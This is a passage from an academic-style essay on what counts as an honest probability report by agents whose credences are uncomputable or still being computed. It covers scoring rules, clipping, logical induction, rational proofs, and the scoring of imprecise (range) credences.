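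An agent with a lower semicomputable credence can't do this. If its running total is 0.40, it knows only that its credence is between 0.40 and 1, so the Brier regret of reporting 0.40 could be anything from 0 to 0.36. No fixed stopping schedule solves the problem. If the agent runs for 2ⁿ steps whenever it wants n digits, it will stop too early for infinitely many n.

One of the numbers 0.00, 0.01, …, 1.00 is within 0.005 of Omega, and an agent might happen to report it. The agent will never find out that this number is right, although it may eventually learn that a number is too low if the running total passes it.

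An agent that reports its running total also always reports too low a number, whereas an ordinary forecaster who rounds will sometimes round up and sometimes down. Which event's probability the agent understates depends on the wording of the question. Suppose its lower bounds are 0.40 for A and 0.35 for not-A. It reports 0.40 if the employer asks about A, but if the employer asks about not-A it reports 0.35, which implies a probability of 0.65 for A.

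Combining the two bounds puts the agent's credence in A between 0.40 and 0.65, so reporting the midpoint, 0.525, would guarantee a regret of at most 0.016. More computation narrows the interval, but only until its width equals the missing mass, which is positive whenever the credence is uncomputable. If the missing mass is 0.2, the agent can never guarantee a regret below 0.01 by reporting the midpoint.

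For a limit computable credence, such as Solomonoff's probability for the next bit, the current estimate provides no bound on its own error. The agent can guarantee only that its Brier regret is at most 0.25, which it could do without computing anything by reporting 0.5. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) constructs approximations to a predictor of this kind whose estimated probabilities for the next symbol add up to at most 1 at every stage, so they look like acceptable probabilities however far they are from the limit.

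### Small probabilities and the log score

Under the log score, a report has to be closer to the agent's credence to be close enough when that credence is small. Suppose an agent's credence is 0.001 and it reports 0.01. Its Brier regret is 0.000081 and its log regret is about 0.0067, roughly 80 times as large. An error of the same size near 0.5 would have a log regret of only about 0.00016. Neyman recommends the log score to employers who care about the difference between low and extremely low probabilities, and such an employer would not consider 0.01 close to 0.001.

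Reporting 0.001 with a credence of 0.01 has twice the log regret of reporting 0.01 with a credence of 0.001. This asymmetry is bad for agents that approximate their credences from below, because they err only by underestimating.

In the extreme case, an agent has to report while its lower bound is still 0. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) describes a randomized machine that prints a natural number. Up to a constant factor, it prints each number with at least as high a probability as any other such machine does. Suppose an agent's credences are these probabilities. If no run it has examined has printed 17, its lower bound for 17 is 0. If it reports 0 and the number turns out to be 17, its penalty is infinite.

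The agent can avoid this by thinking about its own prior. Some simple machine prints 17 with probability 2⁻¹⁸, so if the constant factor for that machine is 4, the agent's credence in 17 is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. It can report that instead of 0. But if its credence is really 0.3, its log regret is still about 3.5. (Under the Brier score it would be 0.09.)

An agent with a computable credence also needs to be careful, but it can solve the problem completely. For example, if it knows its credence is between 0 and 0.002, it can report 0.002 and have a log regret of at most about 0.002.

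### Clipping

People who run the scoring usually avoid infinite penalties by clipping extreme reports. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises any report below 0.000001 to that value, and lowers any report above 0.999999 to that one, before computing the log score. This caps the penalty at about 13.8. On a yes/no question, the clipped rule is still proper. It is no longer strictly proper, because an agent with a credence of one in ten million gets the same score from any report below one in a million, but this does no harm for most purposes.

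Unlike clipping the report, a very similar repair does harm. It puts a floor under the probability given to what actually happened, so that the score is the logarithm of that probability or of 0.001, whichever is larger. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule isn't proper. If an agent's credence is 0.0005 and the answer is yes, it gets the logarithm of 0.001 whether it reports 0.0005 or 0. If the answer is no, a report of 0 gets a perfect score and an honest report gets slightly less, so the agent expects a higher score from reporting 0.

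The incentive to lie extends above the floor. If an agent with a credence p a little over 0.001 reports 0 instead of p, it expects to lose p ln(p/0.001) from the case where the answer is yes and to gain about p from the case where the answer is no. The agent therefore expects to benefit from lying whenever ln(p/0.001) is less than about 1, or p is less than roughly 0.0027. With a credence of 0.002, for example, it expects to gain about 0.0006 by reporting 0. Clipping the report avoids this because a report of 0 then counts as 0.000001 whatever the outcome.

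One can also choose a rule that never needs clipping, such as the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* discusses a family of others between the Brier score and the log score, defined by how much weight each decision threshold t receives. For example, the weights 1/√(t(1 − t)) give a strictly proper rule whose worst penalty is about 1.57. Under this rule, an agent that reports 0 when its credence is 0.01 has a regret of about 0.0013, which is 13 times the Brier regret but still finite.

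All these repairs limit what a bad report can cost. They don't help an agent find out whether its report is bad.

### Which agents the view covers

The view is right about agents with computable credences, such as the agent whose credence is 1/π, or one that starts from a computable prior and learns from measurements with well-behaved noise. Such an agent can guarantee an ε-truthful report for any ε the employer names. Under the log score it has to be careful near 0 and 1, but it can still guarantee a small regret.

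The view doesn't cover an agent whose credence is Omega, one that uses Solomonoff's prior, or one that is certain of every theorem of arithmetic. Their estimates converge, so their reports would eventually be close enough, but they can't guarantee that this will happen by any date an employer might set.

A defender of the view could reply that these agents should estimate how far their computations still have to go and report their best guess at the limit. That may well be sensible, but an agent that does this chooses its report to minimise expected regret according to its present opinion about where the computation will end. It is then no longer obvious that its belief is the limit rather than this present opinion.

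## The view that the belief is what has been computed so far

An agent that can't finish a computation can still have an opinion about where it will end. One view holds that this present opinion is the agent's credence, and that the limit of the computation is only what the agent would believe if it had unlimited time. A bounded agent then always has a number it can report exactly, and under a strictly proper scoring rule it maximizes its expected score by doing so. The agent could get a better number by computing for longer, so it still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the time and resources.

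### Prices for unproved statements

The view needs an account of when an unfinished opinion is reasonable, and ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. The axioms of probability then require everyone, including people who haven't worked the digit out, to be at least as sure that it is a 7 as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

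Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace the axioms with a test that a reasoner can pass while still ignorant. They imagine someone filling in a huge spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of arithmetic. Each day she completes a new column of probabilities, all fractions. She has to write the numbers down to separate what she already believes from what she could infer with more work.

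Each probability is also a price, at which she must buy or sell shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell each day based on the prices, with a running time that grows at most polynomially with the number of days. It exploits the prices if, across all outcomes consistent with the theorems published so far, its losses have a fixed limit and its gains have none. For example, if the reasoner priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was published, gain 50 cents on every share. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

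Safe prices might not exist without some restriction on the traders. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader should then buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 does neither at some price in between. Roughly, their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the combined trader would not trade.

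Many guarantees can then be proved by describing a trader who would profit if they failed. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence when its price is low and selling it when its price is high. The limits form a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1. These limits are not computable, by the Gödelian argument that applies to any agent certain of arithmetic. So for each sentence, a logical inductor has a fraction that it has computed today and a limit that no program can compute in general.

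The digits of π show how different the two can be. Let the nth claim be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If no efficient strategy can pick out claims that are true more often than the rest, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. Each claim's price later goes to $0 or $1, when the digit becomes known.

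Suppose an employer asks on day n whether one of these digits is a 7, and pays by the Brier score once someone has computed it. The inductor reports 0.1. If its credence is today's price, its regret is zero. If its credence is the limit, its regret is 0.01 when the digit isn't a 7 and 0.81 when it is, or 0.09 on average. But nobody would accuse a person who said "one in ten" about an unknown digit of misreporting her belief. It makes more sense to treat the 0.09 as the value of computing the digit first. An agent should compute the digit if it can do so for less than 0.09, and otherwise report 0.1.

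The calibration results also support treating the prices as beliefs. Suppose a logical inductor puts infinitely many sentences from an easily generated list at about 80%, and a proof or disproof exists for each. If the proportion of true sentences settles, it settles at about 80%. For some lists it never settles. For example, a list might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true if one unpredictable digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A good reasoner gives each sentence 50%, but each new block outweighs all the earlier ones together, so the running proportion of truths never stops swinging and she usually looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average gap between price and truth shrinks to zero when the reasoner can find out whether earlier sentences were true before pricing the next one.

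An agent's present opinion isn't always the last number its program printed. For instance, the running total for Omega is always too low, and the agent knows it. Logical inductors avoid this mistake in the long run, because today's price for a sentence comes to match the price the inductor expects to set on a given later day. A defender of the view should similarly define any agent's credence as its estimate after it has allowed for every change it can foresee.

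All these guarantees are about the long run. The algorithm has no useful bound on how many days it takes to produce good prices, and it would still be a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices on the first billion days with nonsense. An employer who wants one report on one day therefore learns very little from knowing that the agent is a logical inductor. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit computable credences applies here too.

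Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't "think about what to think about". It gives an agent a probability each day, but no way to decide whether another day's computation is worth doing.

### What one more flip is worth

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies that decision in a simple case. A coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An expert may flip it as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip, and then reports a probability that the next flip will land heads. The coin is flipped once more, and a proper scoring rule grades her report against the result. After n flips and k heads, her credence is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

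The flips can stand for computation. Meteorologists run a weather model from between 5 and 100 slightly different starting points, and their forecast is roughly the fraction of runs that produce rain. Each run takes computer time, just as each flip costs c. (Sampling many reasoning traces from a language model and counting the answers is similar.) The analogy is imperfect because a flip is evidence about the coin, whereas another run only shows more precisely what the weather model implies. Neyman notes in his thesis that such models do worse than historical averages beyond about ten days, even though they run on some of the world's fastest supercomputers. More runs would not correct the model's errors at that range.

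Under the Brier score the value of a flip is easy to work out. Write m for the expert's credence after n flips. Another flip raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 3) if it lands heads, which she expects with probability m, and lowers it by m/(n + 3) if it lands tails. If she skips the flip, she reports m when a better-informed credence was available, and her regret by that credence is the square of the difference. So the flip is worth

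m × ((1 − m)/(n + 3))² + (1 − m) × (m/(n + 3))² = m(1 − m)/(n + 3)².

At m = 0.5, the first flip raises the expert's expected score by 0.028 and the 101st by about 0.000024. Suppose each flip costs 0.000001. A short-sighted expert, who flips again only if the next flip's expected gain exceeds its cost, stops when (n + 3)² reaches 0.25/0.000001 = 250,000, which is near 500 flips. Her credence is then typically off by √(0.25/500), or about 0.02. She has spent 0.0005 on flips, and her remaining error lowers her expected score by another 0.0005. If her credence is near 0.1 instead, she stops near 300 flips. Neyman and colleagues prove that when the cost per flip is small, an expert who plans ahead flips hardly more often than a short-sighted one.

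The employer has to raise the stakes steeply to reduce the error. The number of flips grows as 1/√c, and the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of flips, so the error is proportional to the fourth root of c. To cut the error from 0.02 to 0.002, the employer has to multiply the stakes by 10,000, and the expert responds with only 100 times as many flips.

She can do this calculation because she knows how coins behave. An agent approximating Omega has no such formula. To decide whether to keep computing, it needs credences about its own computation, and forming those takes computation too. Logical induction provides such credences without a stopping rule. The coin model provides a stopping rule for agents whose computing is like sampling, but neither work combines that rule with logical induction's credences.

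### Which rules buy the most precision

Doubling every reward makes any rule buy more flips, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues set the reward for reporting 0.5 to zero, and make the expected reward of an expert who knows p equal to 1 when averaged over all biases. They then define a rule's *incentivization index* as

∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(1/4) dx,

where G is the convex curve behind the rule and G″(x) measures how sharply it bends at x. For rules that meet some smoothness conditions, the expert's average error approaches 0.95 times the index times c^(1/4) as flips get cheaper. A lower index therefore means more precise reports. The index depends on the bend because a sharper bend makes a small improvement in the expert's credence worth more, so she flips more often when the bias seems to lie there.

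The best possible index is 0.253. The log score has an index of 0.260, the Brier score 0.279 and the spherical score 0.296. A less familiar rule called hs, which gives a score of −√((1 − x)/x) when the expert gave probability x to what happened, has an index of 0.255.

This ranking assumes that the employer cares about the average size of the error. An employer who minds large errors much more than small ones might average the fourth or the sixteenth power of the error instead, which changes the ranking. The table gives each rule's precision as a fraction of the best rule's precision for that measure.

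| Rule | Average error | Squared error | 4th power | 16th power | 64th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hs | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.935 |
| Log | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.959 |
| Brier | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Spherical | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

An employer who wants the smallest average squared error shouldn't pay by the squared error, since both hs and the log score do better. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log curve bends most near 0 and 1 and so encourages extra precision there. The best rules for minimizing high powers of the error barely bend near 0 and 1, so they give an expert little reason to distinguish 98% from 99% and more reason to distinguish 50% from 51%.

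Error falls only with the fourth root of the stakes, so making up a small difference in error between rules takes a much larger increase in the stakes. To match the best rule's average error, an employer who uses the Brier score has to raise the stakes by about half, and one who uses the spherical score has to nearly double them.

The log and hs rules also have unlimited penalties, which few employers could collect. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that payments must lie between zero and a fixed budget. In its basic case, a student faces a yes/no question and initially thinks each answer is equally likely. Effort costs her c and reveals the answer with probability r; otherwise, she learns nothing. The cheapest rule that makes the effort worthwhile pays 2c/r for the right answer, nothing for the wrong one, and c/r for "don't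 know". If c is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the payments are 0.4, 0 and 0.2. A Brier score rescaled so that its lowest payment is zero would need a top payment of 0.8 to make the same effort worthwhile.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) finds that a simple bet of this sort is the best rule for one-dimensional problems in general. Part of the motivation was that the quadratic rule had failed to get students to put enough effort into grading each other's work. The employer pays less for effort with the bet, but loses most of the detail in the report because the bet isn't strictly proper.

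### Paying for a count

An employer can also use a scoring rule to buy the answer to a computation that the employer could never do. One example is counting how many of the 2ⁿ possible assignments to a logical formula's n true/false variables satisfy the formula (make it true). No known method finds the exact count in polynomial time.

In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) call the employer Arthur and the expert Merlin. Merlin has unlimited computing power and cares only about money. He reports a count y of the assignments that satisfy the formula. Arthur picks one assignment at random, checks whether it satisfies the formula, and pays Merlin by the Brier score as if he had reported the probability y/2ⁿ, with a constant added so that the payment is never negative. The true count divided by 2ⁿ is the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula, so Merlin expects the most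 money if he reports the true count. The random assignment lets Arthur score the report at once with one easy check, without verifying the count or waiting for anyone to publish the right answer.

The weakness is the size of the incentive. If Merlin's count is off by one, the implied probability is off by 1/2ⁿ, and his regret is (1/2ⁿ)² = 4⁻ⁿ. (Azar and Micali add the errors for both outcomes, so their figure is twice this.) With 3 variables, reporting 4 assignments instead of 3 gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.375, and a regret of 1/64. With 20 variables, the regret is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. If Arthur paid a million dollars times the score, a miscount of one would cost Merlin about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

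If Merlin has to pay for his own computing, he will check random assignments instead of counting all the satisfying ones, which puts him in the position of the expert with the coin. After 1,000 checks, his expected regret from reporting the fraction that satisfied the formula is at most 0.00025. For a formula with 50 variables, checking the other quadrillion or so assignments would raise his expected reward by no more than that. If each check costs 0.000001 and about half of them succeed, he stops near 500 and reports a count that is typically wrong by about 25 trillion. On the view that a belief is what the agent has computed so far, this is an honest report of his credence that a random assignment satisfies the formula, but it doesn't give Arthur the count he wanted.

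Later work measures this weakness by the *utility gap*. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) defines a protocol as having a utility gap of u if anyone who leads Arthur to a wrong answer loses at least 1/u in expectation, out of a budget of 1.

A small u therefore means a strong protocol. Arthur can always make a wrong answer cost Merlin more by raising the budget, but this is infeasible for the one-message count. With 50 variables, Arthur would need a budget of about 10³⁰ dollars for Merlin to lose one dollar when his count is off by one.

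Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, worry that when the loss is small a prover may "get lazy" and return a default answer without computing anything. They therefore use several provers, who can't communicate once the questioning starts, and cross-check their answers. They require a large loss only when the provers lead Arthur to the wrong final answer. Azar and Micali had earlier required a large loss for every deviation, a stricter standard that their own protocol did not meet. Under the looser standard, two provers and three rounds of messages are enough to solve any problem in NEXP, the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. The loss from a wrong answer stays above a fixed amount however long the input is. One prover can't achieve this for all of NEXP unless two complexity classes that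 most researchers think are different are the same.

The 2018 work shows how the number of hard questions limits the gap when Arthur has very little memory and uses a single round. With a utility gap of u, he can solve exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine could solve by putting about u questions, all at once, to an oracle for NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. One can think of Arthur as spreading a fixed budget over u hard questions, which leaves about 1/u for each. Even a constant number of questions is enough for many optimization problems. Azar's *Super-efficient rational proofs* cuts Arthur's running time to the logarithm of the input's length and still penalizes deviations from the truth heavily, using a budget that grows only polynomially.

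Arthur can also get a large gap for exact counts if he asks more questions. In a classical interactive proof, he questions Merlin over many rounds and accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. If he pays 1 for a claim he accepts and 0 otherwise, a false claim costs Merlin at least 1/3 in expectation. Such proofs exist for counting satisfying assignments. They work because Merlin has to answer follow-up questions that would probably reveal a wrong count, whereas the Brier payment depends only on a single reported number and a single random event.

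### Stopping early and staying honest

The lazy Merlin illustrates the objection that this view makes honesty too easy. An agent that refuses to think still has a belief so far, and it counts as honest if it reports that belief. Neyman and colleagues accept this consequence. In their model, an expert who never flips the coin and says 1/2 is as truthful as one who flips it forever, just less precise.

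A defender can reply that laziness lowers the expert's expected score. An expert who never flips the coin gives up 1/12, or about 0.083, in expected Brier score compared with one who knows p. Neyman and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper rule another flip always has positive expected value before subtracting its cost, so an expert with no other interests never gains by avoiding free information. An employer who wants more thinking can raise the stakes. This reply works well for coins and weather models, where modest stakes produce a useful amount of precision, but poorly for exact counts.

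It also assumes that the agent cares only about the score. Suppose an analyst's boss dislikes high estimates of the risk of an accident. Her credence is 0.2, and she decides to stop work as soon as it falls to 0.1. This gives her less influence over her report than it seems to. If her credence already allows for every change she can foresee, its expected value when she stops is still 0.2, whatever her plan for stopping. She can get down to 0.1 at most 8 times in 9, and she reaches that maximum only if she ends up certain of an accident the other time. If her credences are sound, accidents happen 10% of the time when she reports 0.1.

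The trick works much better for an agent whose estimates drift in a predictable direction. If the analyst knows that her remaining checks usually turn up problems, she can stop before doing them and report the low number on her screen. This can still count as dishonest under the view, because she expects the number to rise and so her credence is higher than what she reports. But to catch her, an outsider would need to know what she expected from the remaining checks.

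The employer faces a harder problem when two honest experts both report 0.5 for the coin. One has never flipped it, and the other has seen 249 heads in 498 flips. Both expect a Brier penalty of 0.25, and tomorrow's flip will give them identical scores. A little more work could change the first expert's report a lot, but not the second's. To tell these cases apart, the employer has to ask for more than the probability.

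## The view that an honest report is a range

An employer who wants to know how much work went into a probability could ask for a range instead of a single number. Some philosophers go further and hold that the belief itself is a range. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) illustrates their position with two coins. You know that one is fair, but all you know about the other, the mystery coin, is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees on a credence of 0.5 for the fair coin. The philosopher James Joyce rejects 0.5 for the mystery coin, because someone who adopts it acts as if she had a reason to rule out the other possible chances. He thinks she should have a set of credences that includes every number from 0.05 to 0.95.

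An agent that can only approximate its probability seems to have an even better reason to report a range. As before, suppose its lower bounds are 0.40 for A and 0.35 for not-A, so it knows only that its probability for A lies between 0.40 and 0.65. If it reports the midpoint, 0.525, the employer can't distinguish it from an agent that has computed its probability as 0.525 to ten digits. A *range report*, which gives a lower and an upper probability, lets the employer tell the two apart.

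### The log score rewards filling the gap

The simplest way to score a range is to treat the two lower bounds as probabilities. Under the log score, the agent then gets ln 0.40 if A happens and ln 0.35 if it doesn't. But the agent could first divide both numbers by their sum, 0.75, and report 0.533 and 0.467. This raises its score by ln(1/0.75), or about 0.288, whether or not A happens. Any other split of the missing 0.25 that gives some to each outcome also raises the score in both cases, so the agent doesn't need any opinion about A to prefer such a report.

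The Brier score has the same effect. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors for both outcomes, adding 0.125 to each bound lowers it by about 0.031 whether or not A happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, recount Bruno de Finetti's general result that a set of forecasts obeys the rules of probability if and only if no change to it is guaranteed to lower its Brier penalty.

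The agent would never have to retract "at least 0.40", but if it fills the gap and reports 0.533, that number could turn out to be too high or too low. For example, normalizing Solomonoff's prior M improves the log score on every possible sequence, but no program can approach the normalized version from below. An employer who pays by the log score therefore pays more for the normalized version.

### Why ranges are hard to score

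Perhaps the employer needs a rule designed for ranges. She could set the penalty to the average of the Brier penalties for the two endpoints. If the range has midpoint m and extends a distance h on either side, the penalty is (1 − m)² + h² if A happens and m² + h² if it doesn't. Either way, it is h² higher than the penalty for reporting the midpoint. For the range from 0.40 to 0.65, the difference is about 0.016.

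She could cancel the h² penalty, but then a range and its midpoint would always get the same score, so the agent would have no reason to report the width correctly. If she adds back more than h², an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 gets its best expected score by reporting 0 to 1, as if it knew nothing.

A graph shows why other rules have the same problem. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty, each precise report q can be plotted as a point whose horizontal position is the reward if A happens, 1 − (1 − q)², and whose height is the reward if A doesn't happen, 1 − q². As q goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a curve from the top left to the bottom right, and no point on the curve is better than another in both outcomes.

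Any rule that scores ranges with numbers assigns each range a point on this plot. If a range is above the curve, it beats some precise report in one outcome and does at least as well in the other, so an agent with that precise credence should lie and report the range. If the range is below the curve, some precise report beats it in the same way. If it is on the curve, it gets the same reward as some precise report in both outcomes. Putting every range on the curve also gives many different ranges identical rewards, because it takes two numbers to specify a range but only one to specify a point on the curve.

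Schoenfield's theorem makes this precise for yes/no questions. It assumes that the rule gives every set of credences a number in each outcome, and that:

- for precise credences, the rule gives 1 for certainty in the truth and 0 for certainty in a falsehood, and varies continuously in between;
- all scores, including those for ranges, are between 0 and 1;
- no belief state scores higher than a set of probabilities in one outcome and at least as high in the other.

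It follows that for every range, some precise credence is at least as accurate whether or not A happens. By continuity, some precise credence gets the same score as the range if A happens. By the third assumption, they must also get the same score if A doesn't happen, since otherwise one would beat the other. Schoenfield doesn't assume strict propriety. The second assumption excludes the log score, but the same proof works for it because it takes every value from minus infinity to 0.

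She concludes that someone who bases all norms of belief on accuracy can't require a range for the mystery coin. Her conclusion depends on the further premise that nobody can be required to hold a belief state if, on every acceptable measure, some alternative is at least as accurate whatever happens.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule with real-number scores is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize this theorem slightly and consider which assumption to reject. Joyce would reject numerical scores, but they reject *strict immodesty*, the requirement that a rational agent always expect its own belief state to be more accurate than any other. They characterize the accuracy measures that are only "mildly" immodest, which roughly means that an agent may regard other states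 as equally good. An employer who used such a measure wouldn't penalize an honest range, but she might not reward it either.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a version with a more demanding definition. They call a rule proper if an honest range has at least as high an expected score as any other report according to every probability in the range. Consider an agent whose range is 0 to 1. Judged by a probability of 0.7, its honest report must do at least as well as a report of exactly 0.7. But an agent whose credence is 0.7 must do at least as well by reporting 0.7 as by reporting 0 to 1. So the two reports tie when judged by 0.7, and the same argument applies to every other probability. Claiming total ignorance is therefore always as good as reporting a precise credence, and the rule can't be strictly proper. It also follows that the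 score can't depend on the report at all. (There is one small exception, since a forecaster who was certain and wrong may get less.)

### Changing what counts as a score

One way around the theorems is to use a *lexicographic* score, a list of numbers compared in order, so that the second matters only if the first ones tie. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found a strictly proper rule of this kind for agents that judge each report by its worst expected score over their range.

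Suppose an employer pays such an agent by the Brier score, plus a bonus of 1 if A happens. If A has probability p, a report of q has an expected reward of 2pq − q². The agent's worst case is p = 0.40, so it maximizes 0.8q − q² and reports 0.40, its lower probability. If the employer asks again but pays the bonus only if A doesn't happen, the agent reports its upper probability, 0.65.

But if she adds the two payments, the agent can guarantee a total of 0.5 by answering 0.5 both times, while the worst expected total from honest answers is about 0.46. A lexicographic score avoids this by never adding the payments, but it is hard to use as a payment because people and programs that care about money care about the total.

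Konek's *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (2023) keeps numerical scores but separates two kinds of error. An agent with the range 0.40 to 0.65 will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A happens, and will sell one for 65 cents or more. Between those prices, it makes no judgment. If A happens, its willingness to sell was a mistake, and its unwillingness to buy at 50 cents was a missed opportunity. Konek compares the bets the agent accepts with those accepted by an ideal agent who knows the outcome, and averages the two kinds of error. An agent with a wider range makes fewer false judgments but misses more true ones.

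Whether a range can beat a precise report depends on the relative weight of the two errors. Suppose we measure each error by the money lost or forgone, added up over all prices. With equal weights, the penalty for a range is the average of the Brier penalties for its endpoints, so a range never beats a precise report. If false judgments get 60% of the weight, the range 0.4 to 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.24 on the Brier scale whatever happens, compared with 0.25 for a precise report of 0.5. Even an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 therefore does better by reporting this range. The only ranges that no other report beats are those where the odds at the upper end are 2.25 times the odds at the lower end. The width then depends on the employer's weights instead of on how little the agent knows. This may be a reasonable way to value caution, but it doesn't help the employer find out how much the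 agent has computed.

For accuracy in general, *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* similarly concludes that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule favor imprecision.

Urbaniak objects that Schoenfield's theorem covers an artificially narrow set of claims. He argues that if we include claims about frequencies, there are clear cases where the agent with precise credences is less accurate. For example, if the employer asks the two coin experts who both reported 0.5 for the probability of 40 to 60 heads in the next 100 flips, the expert who has never flipped the coin should say about 0.21, while the one who has seen 249 heads in 498 flips should say nearly 0.95. But both experts have precise credences, so the example supports asking more questions, and an ordinary scoring rule can grade the answers.

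### Good decisions and trustworthy ranges

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a range can be evaluated only relative to a decision and a model of where the data come from. In their main case, the data come from several groups with different probabilities. The forecast's recipient chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the reported range. Fröhlich and Williamson score the forecast by her average loss in the group where that average is highest.

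If the report has to be the same on every occasion, no report does better than the true set of probabilities. A precise report may do equally well for a particular decision, but any report with a different range does strictly worse than the true range for some decision. A range is therefore most useful to an employer who doesn't yet know what she will use it for.

They also find that the best forecast for making decisions may be a poor guide to how badly those decisions will turn out. Their version of calibration treats the forecaster as an insurer who charges the expected loss under the forecast, or the highest expected loss within the range if the forecast is a range. The forecast is trustworthy if the insurer at least breaks even in every group.

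A forecast can meet one of the two goals and fail the other. Suppose half the mornings in Northport are clear, and rain follows 5% of clear mornings and 45% of cloudy ones. In Southport, 90% of mornings are clear, and rain follows 20% of clear mornings and 45% of cloudy ones. Being wrong about whether to take an umbrella costs 1. Rain is never more likely than not, so nobody in either town should take one. The average loss is then 0.25 in Northport and 0.225 in Southport. No forecast can reduce the Northport loss below 0.25, so a forecaster who uses Northport's percentages everywhere gets the best possible score. But on clear mornings in Southport she would charge 0.05 to insure an average loss of 0.20, and would eventually go bankrupt. If she instead forecasts a 5% to 20% chance of rain on clear mornings and charges 0.20 to cover the worst case, people make the same decisions and the premiums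 cover the losses in both towns.

Fröhlich and Williamson saw the same conflict when they predicted whether Americans had jobs, using the 50 states as groups. They produced ranges by fitting a separate model to each state. The ranges almost never understated the losses, while some of the precise forecasts understated them by a lot. But for each of four decision problems, at least one precise model had a lower worst-state loss on the test data than the ranges did. For example, when the loss was 0.3 for wrongly predicting a job and 0.7 for missing one, the worst-state loss was 0.105 for the best precise model and 0.127 for the ranges.

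These ranges describe real variation among groups. But an agent with an unfinished computation has only one probability, and its range describes its incomplete knowledge of that probability.

### Randomizing what the employer does with the range

Singh and colleagues regain strict propriety by bringing in the employer's decision. They reason that a forecaster with a range can't compare reports without some way of weighing the probabilities in it. The employer has the same problem when she acts on the range, so she needs an *aggregation rule*, such as averaging over the range or preparing for the worst.

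Suppose the decision maker announces her aggregation rule in advance and pays the forecaster a fixed share of whatever her decision earns. Suppose also that the forecaster uses the same rule to compare possible reports. An honest range is then at least as good for the forecaster as any other report, because it leads the decision maker to choose the action that the rule ranks highest for the forecaster's own range.

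This makes the payment proper but not strictly proper. If the decision maker always acts on the midpoint, the forecaster can report 0.525 instead of 0.40 to 0.65 and receive the same payment. If she prepares for the worst and her losses follow the Brier score, she acts on 0.5 for every range that contains it. Singh and colleagues prove that the payment cannot be strictly proper under any single aggregation rule that ranks one action above another whenever the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the range.

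Their solution is for the employer to announce only how she will choose the rule at random. In a simple case, she receives the range, draws a number λ evenly between 0 and 1, and acts on the probability that lies a fraction λ of the way from the bottom of the range to the top. The forecaster evaluates each possible draw using the same point in its own range. If its reported lower end is off by d and its upper end by e, its average regret under the Brier score is

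(d² + de + e²)/3,

which is zero only when both ends are correct. In their simulation, the forecaster's true range was 0.4 to 0.6. With the random draw, only the honest range had the highest expected score, while with a fixed midpoint a report of exactly 0.5 did just as well.

The method's weak point is how the forecaster evaluates the draws. It treats A as having probability 0.40 when λ is 0 and 0.65 when λ is 1, although λ has no connection with A. If it instead averages the payment over λ separately for each outcome, reporting a range of width w costs w²/12 more than reporting the midpoint, whether or not A happens. For the range 0.40 to 0.65, the difference is about 0.005. An agent that compares payments outcome by outcome therefore still prefers the midpoint, so the method works only for agents that use the employer's draw of λ to weigh their own probabilities.

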